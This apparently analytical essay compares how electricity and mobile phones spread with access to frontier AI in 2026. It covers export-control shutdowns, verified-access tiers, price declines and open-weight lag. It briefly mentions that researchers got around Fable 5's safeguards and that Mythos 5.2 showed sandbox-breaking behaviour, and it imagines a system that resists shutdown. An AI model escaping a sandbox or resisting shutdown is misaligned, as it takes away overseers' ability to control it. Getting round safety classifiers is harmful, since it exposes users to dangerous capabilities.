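Some people can wait decades for a technology that their country adopted early, and national figures may not show this. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882. By 1930, 84.8% of homes in American cities and small towns had electricity, but only 10.4% of farms did (Morris, 2011, *The Rural Electrification of Northeast Mississippi*).

Engineering was not the main obstacle to rural electrification in the United States. *Rural Lines—USA*, a history by the Rural Electrification Administration, the federal agency that eventually ran the programme, dates the necessary methods to about 1915. By then engineers could send power 100 miles, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station. Farmers also had uses for electricity. In 1923 the electricity industry organised a study near Red Wing, Minnesota, where a six-mile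 line served 20 farms and ten of the farmhouses received nearly every electrical appliance then available. The farmers' electricity bills rose, but their operating costs fell.

Power companies stayed away from rural areas mainly because farms were far apart. According to Econ Focus' *Electrifying Rural America* (2020), the companies estimated that a line would cost up to $2,000 a mile, more than $30,000 in 2020 money. A mile of line could serve hundreds of customers in a city but might serve only three in the country, at up to $667 each for the line alone. Companies that did extend their lines usually made farmers pay for construction in advance and then charged them more for power than city customers paid.

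The companies also expected farmers to use very little electricity. The engineer Morris Cooke, who became the first head of the federal agency, complained in *Electrifying the Countryside* (1935) that they treated a farmer as a small household instead of a potential buyer of power for machinery. The companies had little reason to hurry, since by the 1930s large holding companies owned many of them and few rivals competed for rural territory.

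President Franklin Roosevelt created the agency in May 1935 with $100 million to lend. Cooke first expected private companies to do most of the work. An industry committee offered to take the whole sum, but told him that very few farms needing electricity for major operations lacked it. At the time, 89% of farms had no connection. Cooke rejected the proposal, and in 1936 Congress passed a law giving preference to public bodies and non-profit associations.

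Most of the money went to customer-owned co-operatives. Farmers paid $5 to join, held meetings, and drew possible routes for the wires on road maps. If they could sign up about three members for each mile of line, the agency was likely to approve a loan. Its engineers spaced the poles further apart, used simpler wiring, and bought materials in bulk, which brought the average cost below $825 a mile by the end of the 1930s. With three farms to a mile, that was about $275 per farm, or about $16 a year if repaid over 25 years at 3% interest, and the co-operatives often borrowed at lower rates.

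The loans also covered home wiring and appliances. The power companies had asked for this, arguing that farmers would otherwise use too little electricity to keep the service going. Econ Focus cites research by the economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram, who consider this credit crucial to the programme's success. Co-operatives bought most of their power from private companies, and were able to negotiate lower prices partly because the agency was willing to finance rival power stations.

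The first 10.9% of farms had taken 53 years to connect. About half had electricity by the end of the Second World War, ten years after the programme began, although the war had slowed construction. By 1953, more than 90% had it, according to NRECA, the co-operatives' national association. Borrowers defaulted on less than 1% of the loans. Cheap credit was a subsidy, but the low losses suggest that many farms had been worth connecting all along.

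The historian Richard Hirsh gives Washington less of the credit. In *Powering American Farms* (2023), as Virginia Tech describes it, he points out that private companies quadrupled the number of farms with electricity between 1923 and 1933, and that rural enthusiasts in the industry built up knowledge the federal programme later used. One reviewer agrees that the companies did not wholly ignore farmers but complains that Hirsh often takes the industry's promoters at their word. Private progress had also nearly stopped by the time the agency opened, since the proportion of farms with power rose by only half a percentage point between 1930 and 1935. The Depression may explain the stall as well as the companies' indifference does, and nobody can be sure how quickly they would have resumed connecting farms.

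A government can also pay for lines that hardly anyone uses. Masselus (2024) followed 41 rural communities in Rwanda for up to ten years after a large programme connected them to the grid. Almost half of the households still had no connection. Those with electricity used little, and their use did not grow over time. American farmers had been much better able to pay. Cooke cited a survey of the Mississippi Valley in which four farms had telephones and seven had cars for every one that had electricity.

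### Mobile phones

Mobile phones reached poor countries without anything like the American farm programme. Private companies built most of the networks, under government licences, because they expected to make money. One mast could serve every village within several miles without a wire to each house, and customers could buy credit in very small amounts. Many people who had never had a landline got a mobile phone.

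In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (World Intellectual Property Organization, 2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies. Electricity took an average of 49 years to reach a country, mobile phones took 14, and fourth-generation (4G) networks took two.

Fink and colleagues also report that poorer countries now use these networks as deeply as rich ones, or more so: 110% of the rich-country level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. They see this as evidence that digital technology may narrow the old gap. But they measured network use by counting the people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. They put depth of use for phones themselves at 43% of the rich-country level. That estimate relies on a 2009 dataset, from before cheap smartphones became common, so the gap has probably shrunk. It is much too early to conclude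 that faster arrival has solved the problem of shallow use.

### How much the inventors kept

Phones and electricity could have spread this widely while nearly all the benefit went to the companies selling them. The economist William Nordhaus (2004) tested that possibility in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Schumpeterian profits, named after Joseph Schumpeter, are the extra profits innovators earn until others copy them. Nordhaus compared productivity with profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept most of the savings from cheaper production, profits would have been much higher when productivity was growing fast. If competition forced them to pass the savings on, prices would have fallen instead.

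He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the savings at first, and that this share then shrank by about 20% a year. Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year for ever. The inventor gets $7 in the first year and $5.60 in the second, and less than $1 in the tenth. All those payments together come to $35, while everyone else goes on saving almost $100 every year. In a simplified form, the innovator's share of the total value is

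α · r/(r + λ)

where α (alpha) is the share at the start, λ (lambda) is the rate at which it shrinks, and r is the rate at which people discount future benefits. With r at about 9%, the formula gives 2.2%, which was Nordhaus's estimate.

Most of the other 98% went to buyers through lower prices. This is the best historical evidence that a technology can make its inventors very rich and still do far more for everyone else. At that rate, an invention worth $1 trillion would bring its inventors $22 billion and the rest of society $978 billion. But only people who buy the product, or something made with it, gain from a lower price. American farmers in 1930 got very little of the benefit from electric light, regardless of how much profit light bulb companies made.

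Nordhaus's figure also depends on competitors catching up. If an AI company could keep half of the savings at first, and its share shrank by only 5% a year, it would keep about a third of the total under the same formula. A more basic limitation is that he left out the ordinary return owners earn on any capital, innovative or not. In Restrepo's model of full automation, that return makes up nearly all income. Innovators could therefore keep as little as they did in the twentieth century while the owners of data centres received almost everything.

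### When wages fell behind

Most people were workers, and the industrial revolution took a long time to raise their pay. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this delay after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that British industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. According to the estimates Allen used, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

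Allen thinks wages stalled and later recovered for the same reason. In his account, new machinery made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Workers did not share in these profits, but owners saved much of the money and invested it in more machinery. Eventually there was enough capital for the new methods, and each worker had more equipment to work with. Wages then began to rise along with output.

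Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, used newer data and found a much smaller gap. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he calculated that output per worker rose by 44% between 1770 and 1840 and real wages by 27%. He also disputes that profits grew at workers' expense. Allen's figures show labour's share of national income falling from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts's show it rising to 60%. Profits did take a larger share, but Crafts finds that it came from landowners, whose rents fell from 22% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

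The disagreement about labour's share comes largely from a choice of prices. If a mill pays its weavers the same wage while the price of cloth halves, their labour costs the owner twice as much cloth. But a weaver who spends most of her wage on bread is no better off if bread still costs the same. Crafts argues that labour's share should be calculated using the prices of what the country produced, which fell faster than the cost of living. The cost of living matters more for judging how ordinary people fared, and even Crafts's figures show real wages only 12% higher in 1820 than in 1770, a period long enough to span a person's whole working life.

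Others are more optimistic. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, more than output per worker did, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put the rise at 35%. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either alternative. Crafts also points out that Britain's population grew by more than 1% a year between 1770 and 1820, which in earlier times would have cut wages by about a quarter, so a small rise was quite an achievement.

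The averages don't describe what happened to some workers. Handloom weavers did well at first, because machines had made yarn cheap but weaving was still done by hand. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, and by 1820 there were 240,000 of them. Then factories installed power looms. By 1830 the weavers' pay had fallen back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 of them were left. Their wages followed the same pattern as in the earlier example of calculation and repair, where pay soared while machines did half of the job and collapsed when machines could do the rest.

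### How far the comparison holds

AI should reach people faster than any of these technologies did. Much of the 42-year average delay was spent laying track, stringing wires and building factories, but an AI company can offer a new model over existing networks within days. The old delays are therefore a poor guide to how soon people with phones will be able to use a very capable system. They are a better guide for physical things that AI might design, such as a cheap house or a better water supply, unless robots also make construction much faster.

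Getting AI to people quickly doesn't solve the problem Masselus found in Rwanda, where people had a power line nearby but little to plug into it. A free medical diagnosis is worth much less to someone who can't afford the treatment. The American programme worked partly because it paid for the things that made electricity useful, and a government that wanted AI to reach everyone might have to do something similar. Roosevelt's government had reasons to help farmers that might not last. Farmers voted, their organisations campaigned for the 1936 law, and the country needed them to grow its food.

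The comparison with a singularity is weakest on work. Earlier technologies destroyed particular jobs but made human labour more valuable in general. Lewis and Severnini, in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, found that electricity increased agricultural employment in the short run, and that more people lived on farms. In industrial Britain the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, as new kinds of work required more people. The weavers' children could look for jobs in mills, shops or offices. If superhuman AI could also control capable robots, displaced workers might have no such jobs to move to.

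Allen's explanation, that wages eventually recovered because the new machines needed workers, would then fail as well. Machines that could run without people might keep accumulating forever without raising anyone's pay, as happens in Restrepo's model once AI can do every job.

Losing that effect could also slow the spread of the technology itself. Most people bought their telephones, cars and refrigerators with wages that were rising, partly because of other new technologies. Cheap credit worked for American farmers because they earned enough to repay it. If superhuman AI pushed wages down, the prices of its products would have to fall faster than incomes, or someone other than the customer would have to pay.

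No earlier technology has replaced human workers in general, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen if one did. The economist Wassily Leontief suggested that the nearest precedent was the horse. For most of the nineteenth century, railways and growing cities created more work for horses, which hauled goods to and from stations. Then lorries and tractors took over nearly all their work, and their numbers collapsed. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike horses, can vote, own shares and form co-operatives.

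## Who was allowed to use the strongest AI in 2026

In 2026, some people with the money and skill to use the strongest AI models could not get access because Anthropic or the US government had not approved them as users. An American farmer in 1930 went without electricity because no company would run a line to the farm, but a farmer who could afford a generator was free to buy one.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

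On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could write code to exploit them. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that received the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Their task was to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

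By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, from more than 15 countries. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need access to such tools.

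A week later Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### The order of June 12

The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who said the Commerce Department sent the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in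 real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that several weaker models, including rivals', could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The company also says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

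*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that on June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported method but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and a large amount of compute.

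OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to about 20 partners, each approved by the US government. The Next Web (2026) calls this the first time an American company launched a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, under a government-managed access list. An executive order of June 2 had set up only a voluntary review before release. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it agreed to the government's request as the best path to a wider release, but that such a process should not become the long-term default. Quartz (2026) reported that the public began to get Sol on July 9, after the Trump administration approved it.

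### Britain and the European Union

Foreign institutions waited longer for Mythos. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Negotiations over the terms were slow, and the June order complicated them. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, but ENISA did not get that version.

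The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested Anthropic's earlier models before their release, did not get access to Mythos 5.1 either. Its director wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* adds, citing Politico, that the White House asked both companies later in September to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

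Britain regained access in October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported the change of policy on October 11. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, then confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it remains unclear whether the institute tested Mythos 5.1. The institute did test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Narayan was confident that the access would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

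### What the public version leaves out

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the current versions, are the same underlying model. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor users' requests to Fable and its responses. If they detect a risky request, an older, weaker model replies instead. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a test of scientific work. The two cost the same, so users can't get access to Mythos, the restricted version, by paying more.

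Most users lose little by using Fable instead of Mythos, and an accountant or a novelist may never notice the difference. Verdict reports that when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said the model's safeguards were triggering in less than 5% of sessions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

Fable's restrictions would probably affect biologists, because its classifiers block most biology research tasks. They also block the simulated attacks that security specialists use to test systems. The limits on biology could slow down independent scientists who lack approval to use Mythos, and delay some of the medical progress that people hope a singularity would bring. Patients could still take a drug that an approved laboratory had designed with Mythos.

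For ordinary work, paying matters more than passing a security check. Fable 5.2 is available only on paid plans. It scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work. Most people who use AI do not pay for it. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that ChatGPT has just over 50 million paying subscribers out of more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in 18.

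### Who gets what in December 2026

Anthropic introduced three levels of verified access on October 6. The table combines the conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with the plans listed in *Claude Fable 5.2*. Life scientists apply through a separate programme.

| User | What Anthropic offers | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Weaker models than Fable 5.2 | Anyone with an account |
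| Paid | Fable 5.2, with weaker models answering risky requests | Anyone on a paid plan |
| Defense Access | Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, such as analysing malware | Organisations and individuals who do security work and verify their identity |
| Red Team Access | Mythos 5.2 for authorised simulated attacks | Specialist organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Specialized Access | Mythos 5.2 for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government, up to 25 users each |

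Access is now much wider than it was in April. An independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The entry rules concern applicants' work and security practices, regardless of nationality. But people on the free plan cannot apply, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

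OpenAI has a similar system. In June it gave unrestricted use of its models for cybersecurity only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Some customers get results from Mythos without direct access to it. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use a Mythos model to scan their software for flaws and suggest fixes, but they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user could then steer the model. The same approach could spread the benefits of a superhuman system that its owners considered too dangerous to release, although the owners would choose which results to share.

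### Models that stay inside the companies

Even Specialized Access doesn't include Anthropic's newest model. METR, which tests advanced AI, estimated in November that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this estimate refers to an unreleased model one step newer than the one behind Mythos 5.2, though he considers the two reasonably close in ability.

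At 1.9 times the usual speed, a year's research takes a little over six months. The builders can use the time saved to make an even better model, which is the feedback loop Good described. A private lead in AI research could therefore grow in a way that a private lead in a field like writing advertisements would not.

Outsiders know little about how large these leads are. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and other kinds of evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have let METR test internal models and see confidential evidence. METR wrote its own conclusions, but the companies decided which confidential evidence it could publish.

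### Safety for many, advantage for a few

The best argument for restricting Mythos is that people can benefit from it without using it. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says each round of work with a new Claude model has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Everyone who uses Firefox gets the fixes free. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, criminals could have looked for the same bugs while Mozilla was still fixing them.

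A head start for defenders only helps if they use it in time. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. The restriction may also fail to keep unauthorised users out. Within about two weeks of the announcement, there were claims that some had gained access to Mythos, which a security specialist quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) thought would make defenders without access more anxious. The restriction also loses most of its value once another company releases a similar model, especially one that anyone can download.

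Restricting access also gives the chosen organisations an advantage over their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also need an AI company's permission to use its best models. Large firms usually have the certificates and audits that Anthropic asks for. A new firm with equally good staff may lack them and lose clients to a competitor with Mythos. Anthropic accepts some smaller firms on other evidence, such as two certified testers and a reference from a client.

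The June order had a different effect because it restricted access by nationality and covered Fable as well as Mythos. A translator in Brazil and a security researcher in Germany lost the same tool, whatever they used it for. Allied governments complained. The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to the news site Minval Politika, citing Financial Times reporting. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

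Nationality checks would make a future order more divisive. Americans lost access to Fable in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners, which gave American customers a reason to want the order lifted. With nationality checks, the company could obey the same order while keeping the model available to Americans, and most of the people who lost access would have no vote in the United States.

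### Cutting off a superhuman system

Everyone lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one evening. More than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos after two weeks, and the public regained access to Fable after 19 days, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not testing Mythos 5 until about three months after the order. Anthropic negotiated with US agencies and worked with companies such as Amazon on the evidence, while its customers had no part in the decision and no warning.

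Delays like these do limited damage while AI improves at its present speed, but they would leave people much further behind during a singularity. A country that got access three months late might find that others had already made the important decisions.

The episode is mildly reassuring about safety, since a government could get a very capable model withdrawn worldwide within hours. That worked because the model ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled, and because Anthropic obeyed. It is weak evidence about what would happen with a system that could resist being switched off, or one that a government was itself using as a weapon.

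The order also let Anthropic's American staff keep using both models. A similar order during a singularity could cut off billions of customers while the system's builders and the government that issued the order kept access. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, which make money by selling access, both pressed to widen it. A company that could earn more by using a superhuman system itself would have less reason to object to a ban on selling it.

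## How fast advanced AI becomes cheap, copied and used

A company or government can keep people away from the newest AI model only until someone else sells the same abilities more cheaply or publishes a model that anyone can download. *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014) is an exchange of letters about whether such delays do lasting harm. Joseph Ting, a health researcher at Queensland University of Technology, feared that people who could afford to enhance their bodies and minds would outdo, outlive and perhaps exploit everyone else. Ray Kurzweil replied that the price of information technology falls by about 50% a year. Using mobile phones as his example, he said that only the rich can afford a new technology at first, when it doesn't work very well, and that it is almost free by the time engineers have perfected it.

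Ting accepted the example but pointed out that an average buyer in sub-Saharan Africa got a much worse phone than the latest iPhone, and a slower network to use it on. He expected a similar gap in enhancements. The cheap versions would improve, but so would the best ones, and the very rich would stay ahead.

Kurzweil compared what a poor person can buy now with what a rich person could buy some years ago, whereas Ting compared what the two can buy at the same time. Both can be right, and the figures for AI so far support both.

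### The price of a fixed ability

AI has become cheaper much faster than Kurzweil's rule predicts. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. It finds that this price falls by about 47% every three months, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

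Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article about the study, lists how fast other technologies became cheaper. The table's last column shows how long prices take to fall a hundredfold at each rate.

| Technology | Period | Price falls each year by a factor of | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home electricity in the United States | 1892–1973 | 1.05 | 94 |
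| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16 | 31 |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51 | 11 |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84 | 7.6 |
| AI of a fixed ability | since 2023 | 13 | 1.8 |

A person who earns $80,000 a year earns 100 times as much as someone who earns $800. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, in less than two years the poorer person will be able to buy today's AI for the same share of income that the richer person spends on it now. If prices fall at Kurzweil's rate of 50% a year, the wait would be more than six and a half years.

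The price of an AI ability falls more slowly as the ability gets older. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score and 32% a quarter two years later. At the slower rate, a hundredfold fall takes three years. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up.

These figures probably overstate what customers save. The calculation assumes a user who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, which few people do, and developers may train their models to do well on particular tests. One reader of the study objected that finished work also requires retries, checking and a person's time to approve it, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. Another suspected that investors were subsidising users. The AI companies have certainly lost money. Freedom Bunker's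 *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at about $13.5 billion. But subsidies can't account for much of a 13-fold yearly fall. If every company doubled its prices tomorrow, the usual rate of decline would bring them back to today's level in a little over three months.

### Why the best results can cost more

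*The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, found that the price of a given ability fell somewhat more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year. It also found that much of the progress on difficult tests required more expensive models. The best available results can become more expensive even as the price of a given ability falls, because people use the savings to attempt harder things.

Agents have made this more common. A chatbot answers a question once, while an agent may read hundreds of files and test several approaches, using compute at every step. Suppose answering a question costs one cent and an agent needs a thousand times as much compute for a small job, so the job costs $10. A year later the same job costs 77 cents. But by then a leading company might put a hundred agents on a project that takes each of them 20 times as long, and pay $1,540 for something no AI could have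 done before. A customer who wants only the small job saves more than $9, but one who wants the best result available pays 154 times as much as a year earlier.

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that developers pay for training a model once, but someone has to pay for this extra thinking every time the model is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues in response that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls so quickly. That should help people who can wait a year or two, but not those who have to match what the leaders are doing now.

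Researchers at OpenAI are using much more AI, and the gap between the median and the heaviest users is widening. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. At that rate, the median researcher uses the equivalent of the world's yearly economic output per person in about six days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, an increase of 105%. That was about 9.6 times as much as the median, up from 7.6 times in September. These figures are based on the list prices outside developers pay, so the real cost to OpenAI is lower.

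Kurzweil's claim that a technology is expensive only while it works badly doesn't fit advanced AI very well. OpenAI's researchers are using the most expensive AI in history because it works better than anything before it. His claim is true only in the sense that today's best agents will seem to work badly compared with the cheap ones of 2028.

### Having an agent, a good agent, or many

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three kinds of inequality: in access to AI agents, in the quality of those agents, and in the number a person can run. Quality includes an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, and access to databases and tools. These advantages multiply, so a company with a thousand excellent agents is much further ahead of a person with one mediocre agent than it would be with an advantage in number or quality alone. Sharp and colleagues add that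 some people get more out of the same agent than others, so even equal access would leave some inequality.

Cheap AI mainly makes agents more widely available. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to offer basic agents widely at low cost and charge extra for better ones, and they think "good enough" agents could give almost everyone basic abilities. Cheaper computing does less to equalise how many agents people run, because those who already run many can also afford to run more. At OpenAI, agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from half a day. According to a Russian news report on the company's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), by mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

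Most businesses don't work like this yet. Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, looked at when its customers use AI. Agents running around the clock would run on Sundays too, but Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share of the week's AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. This is probably because employees still start most of the work during office hours. These companies could afford more agents and didn't run them, so money can't be the only reason the AI laboratories are so far ahead. Even OpenAI's researchers, who know the systems unusually well and whose work happens on computers, can't leave the agents alone for long, because agents finish only 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

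There may not be enough computing capacity for everyone to use agents as OpenAI's staff do. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon run at once, assuming they use cheap models. That would be one agent for every four people, and giving everyone four agents would take 16 times as many. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued, there could be enough capacity in another two years or so, but the way companies sell computing would not lead them to share it equally.

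### Models that anyone can download

Competition is one reason prices fall, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make it harder for a few companies to keep an ability to themselves. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how many days these models trail closed ones. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

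A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. By Epoch AI's own index, the best open models have been four months behind on average since January. Raschka also notes that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the public is further behind them than the measured lag.

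Open models lag further behind in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well in cybersecurity as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The gap was about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

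The estimated gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, and open models may have gained more from this than closed ones. Estimates of past gaps also differ. The 17-test comparison finds the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, but a chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the widest gap on record, nearly ten months, a month earlier. "About three months" is therefore best read as the low end of a range.

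The delay could also get longer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimated delay of up to nine months for Chinese models, which include most of the best open ones. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. American companies have also made their models harder to copy by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers.

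Few people can run the best open models themselves. The published files of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla scored the best model that fits on a single server 10 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on a single chip 23 points below. A village clinic could still rent a large open model from any company that hosts it, and competition between hosts would stop them from charging much more than the computing costs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run at home on a consumer graphics chip matched the leading systems from a year or less before.

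Downloaded copies also give their owners some security. The original developer can't alter a copy that someone else runs, as the UK institute (AISI) notes, and an order like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June could not recall it. That permanence also makes open models useful to criminals, who can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. So far ordinary people don't seem to have suffered much from this. Epoch AI polled American adults in June and September and detected no rise in the share who had been victims of cyber incidents.

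### What a delay of three months means

Whether three months is a short time depends on how fast the leaders are moving. METR measures progress by the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The best public models have reached about 27 hours. Someone who is L months behind the leaders therefore faces a gap of

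2^(L/3.6)

This gives about 1.8 for a three-month delay and about 10 for a twelve-month delay. The table shows the longest tasks that people with older models could delegate now and, if the doubling continues, in a year.

| Delay | Leaders' advantage | Longest task now, when leaders manage 27 hours | Longest task in a year, when leaders manage 272 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 15 hours | 153 hours |
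| 6.5 months | 3.5-fold | 8 hours | 78 hours |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 2.7 hours | 27 hours |
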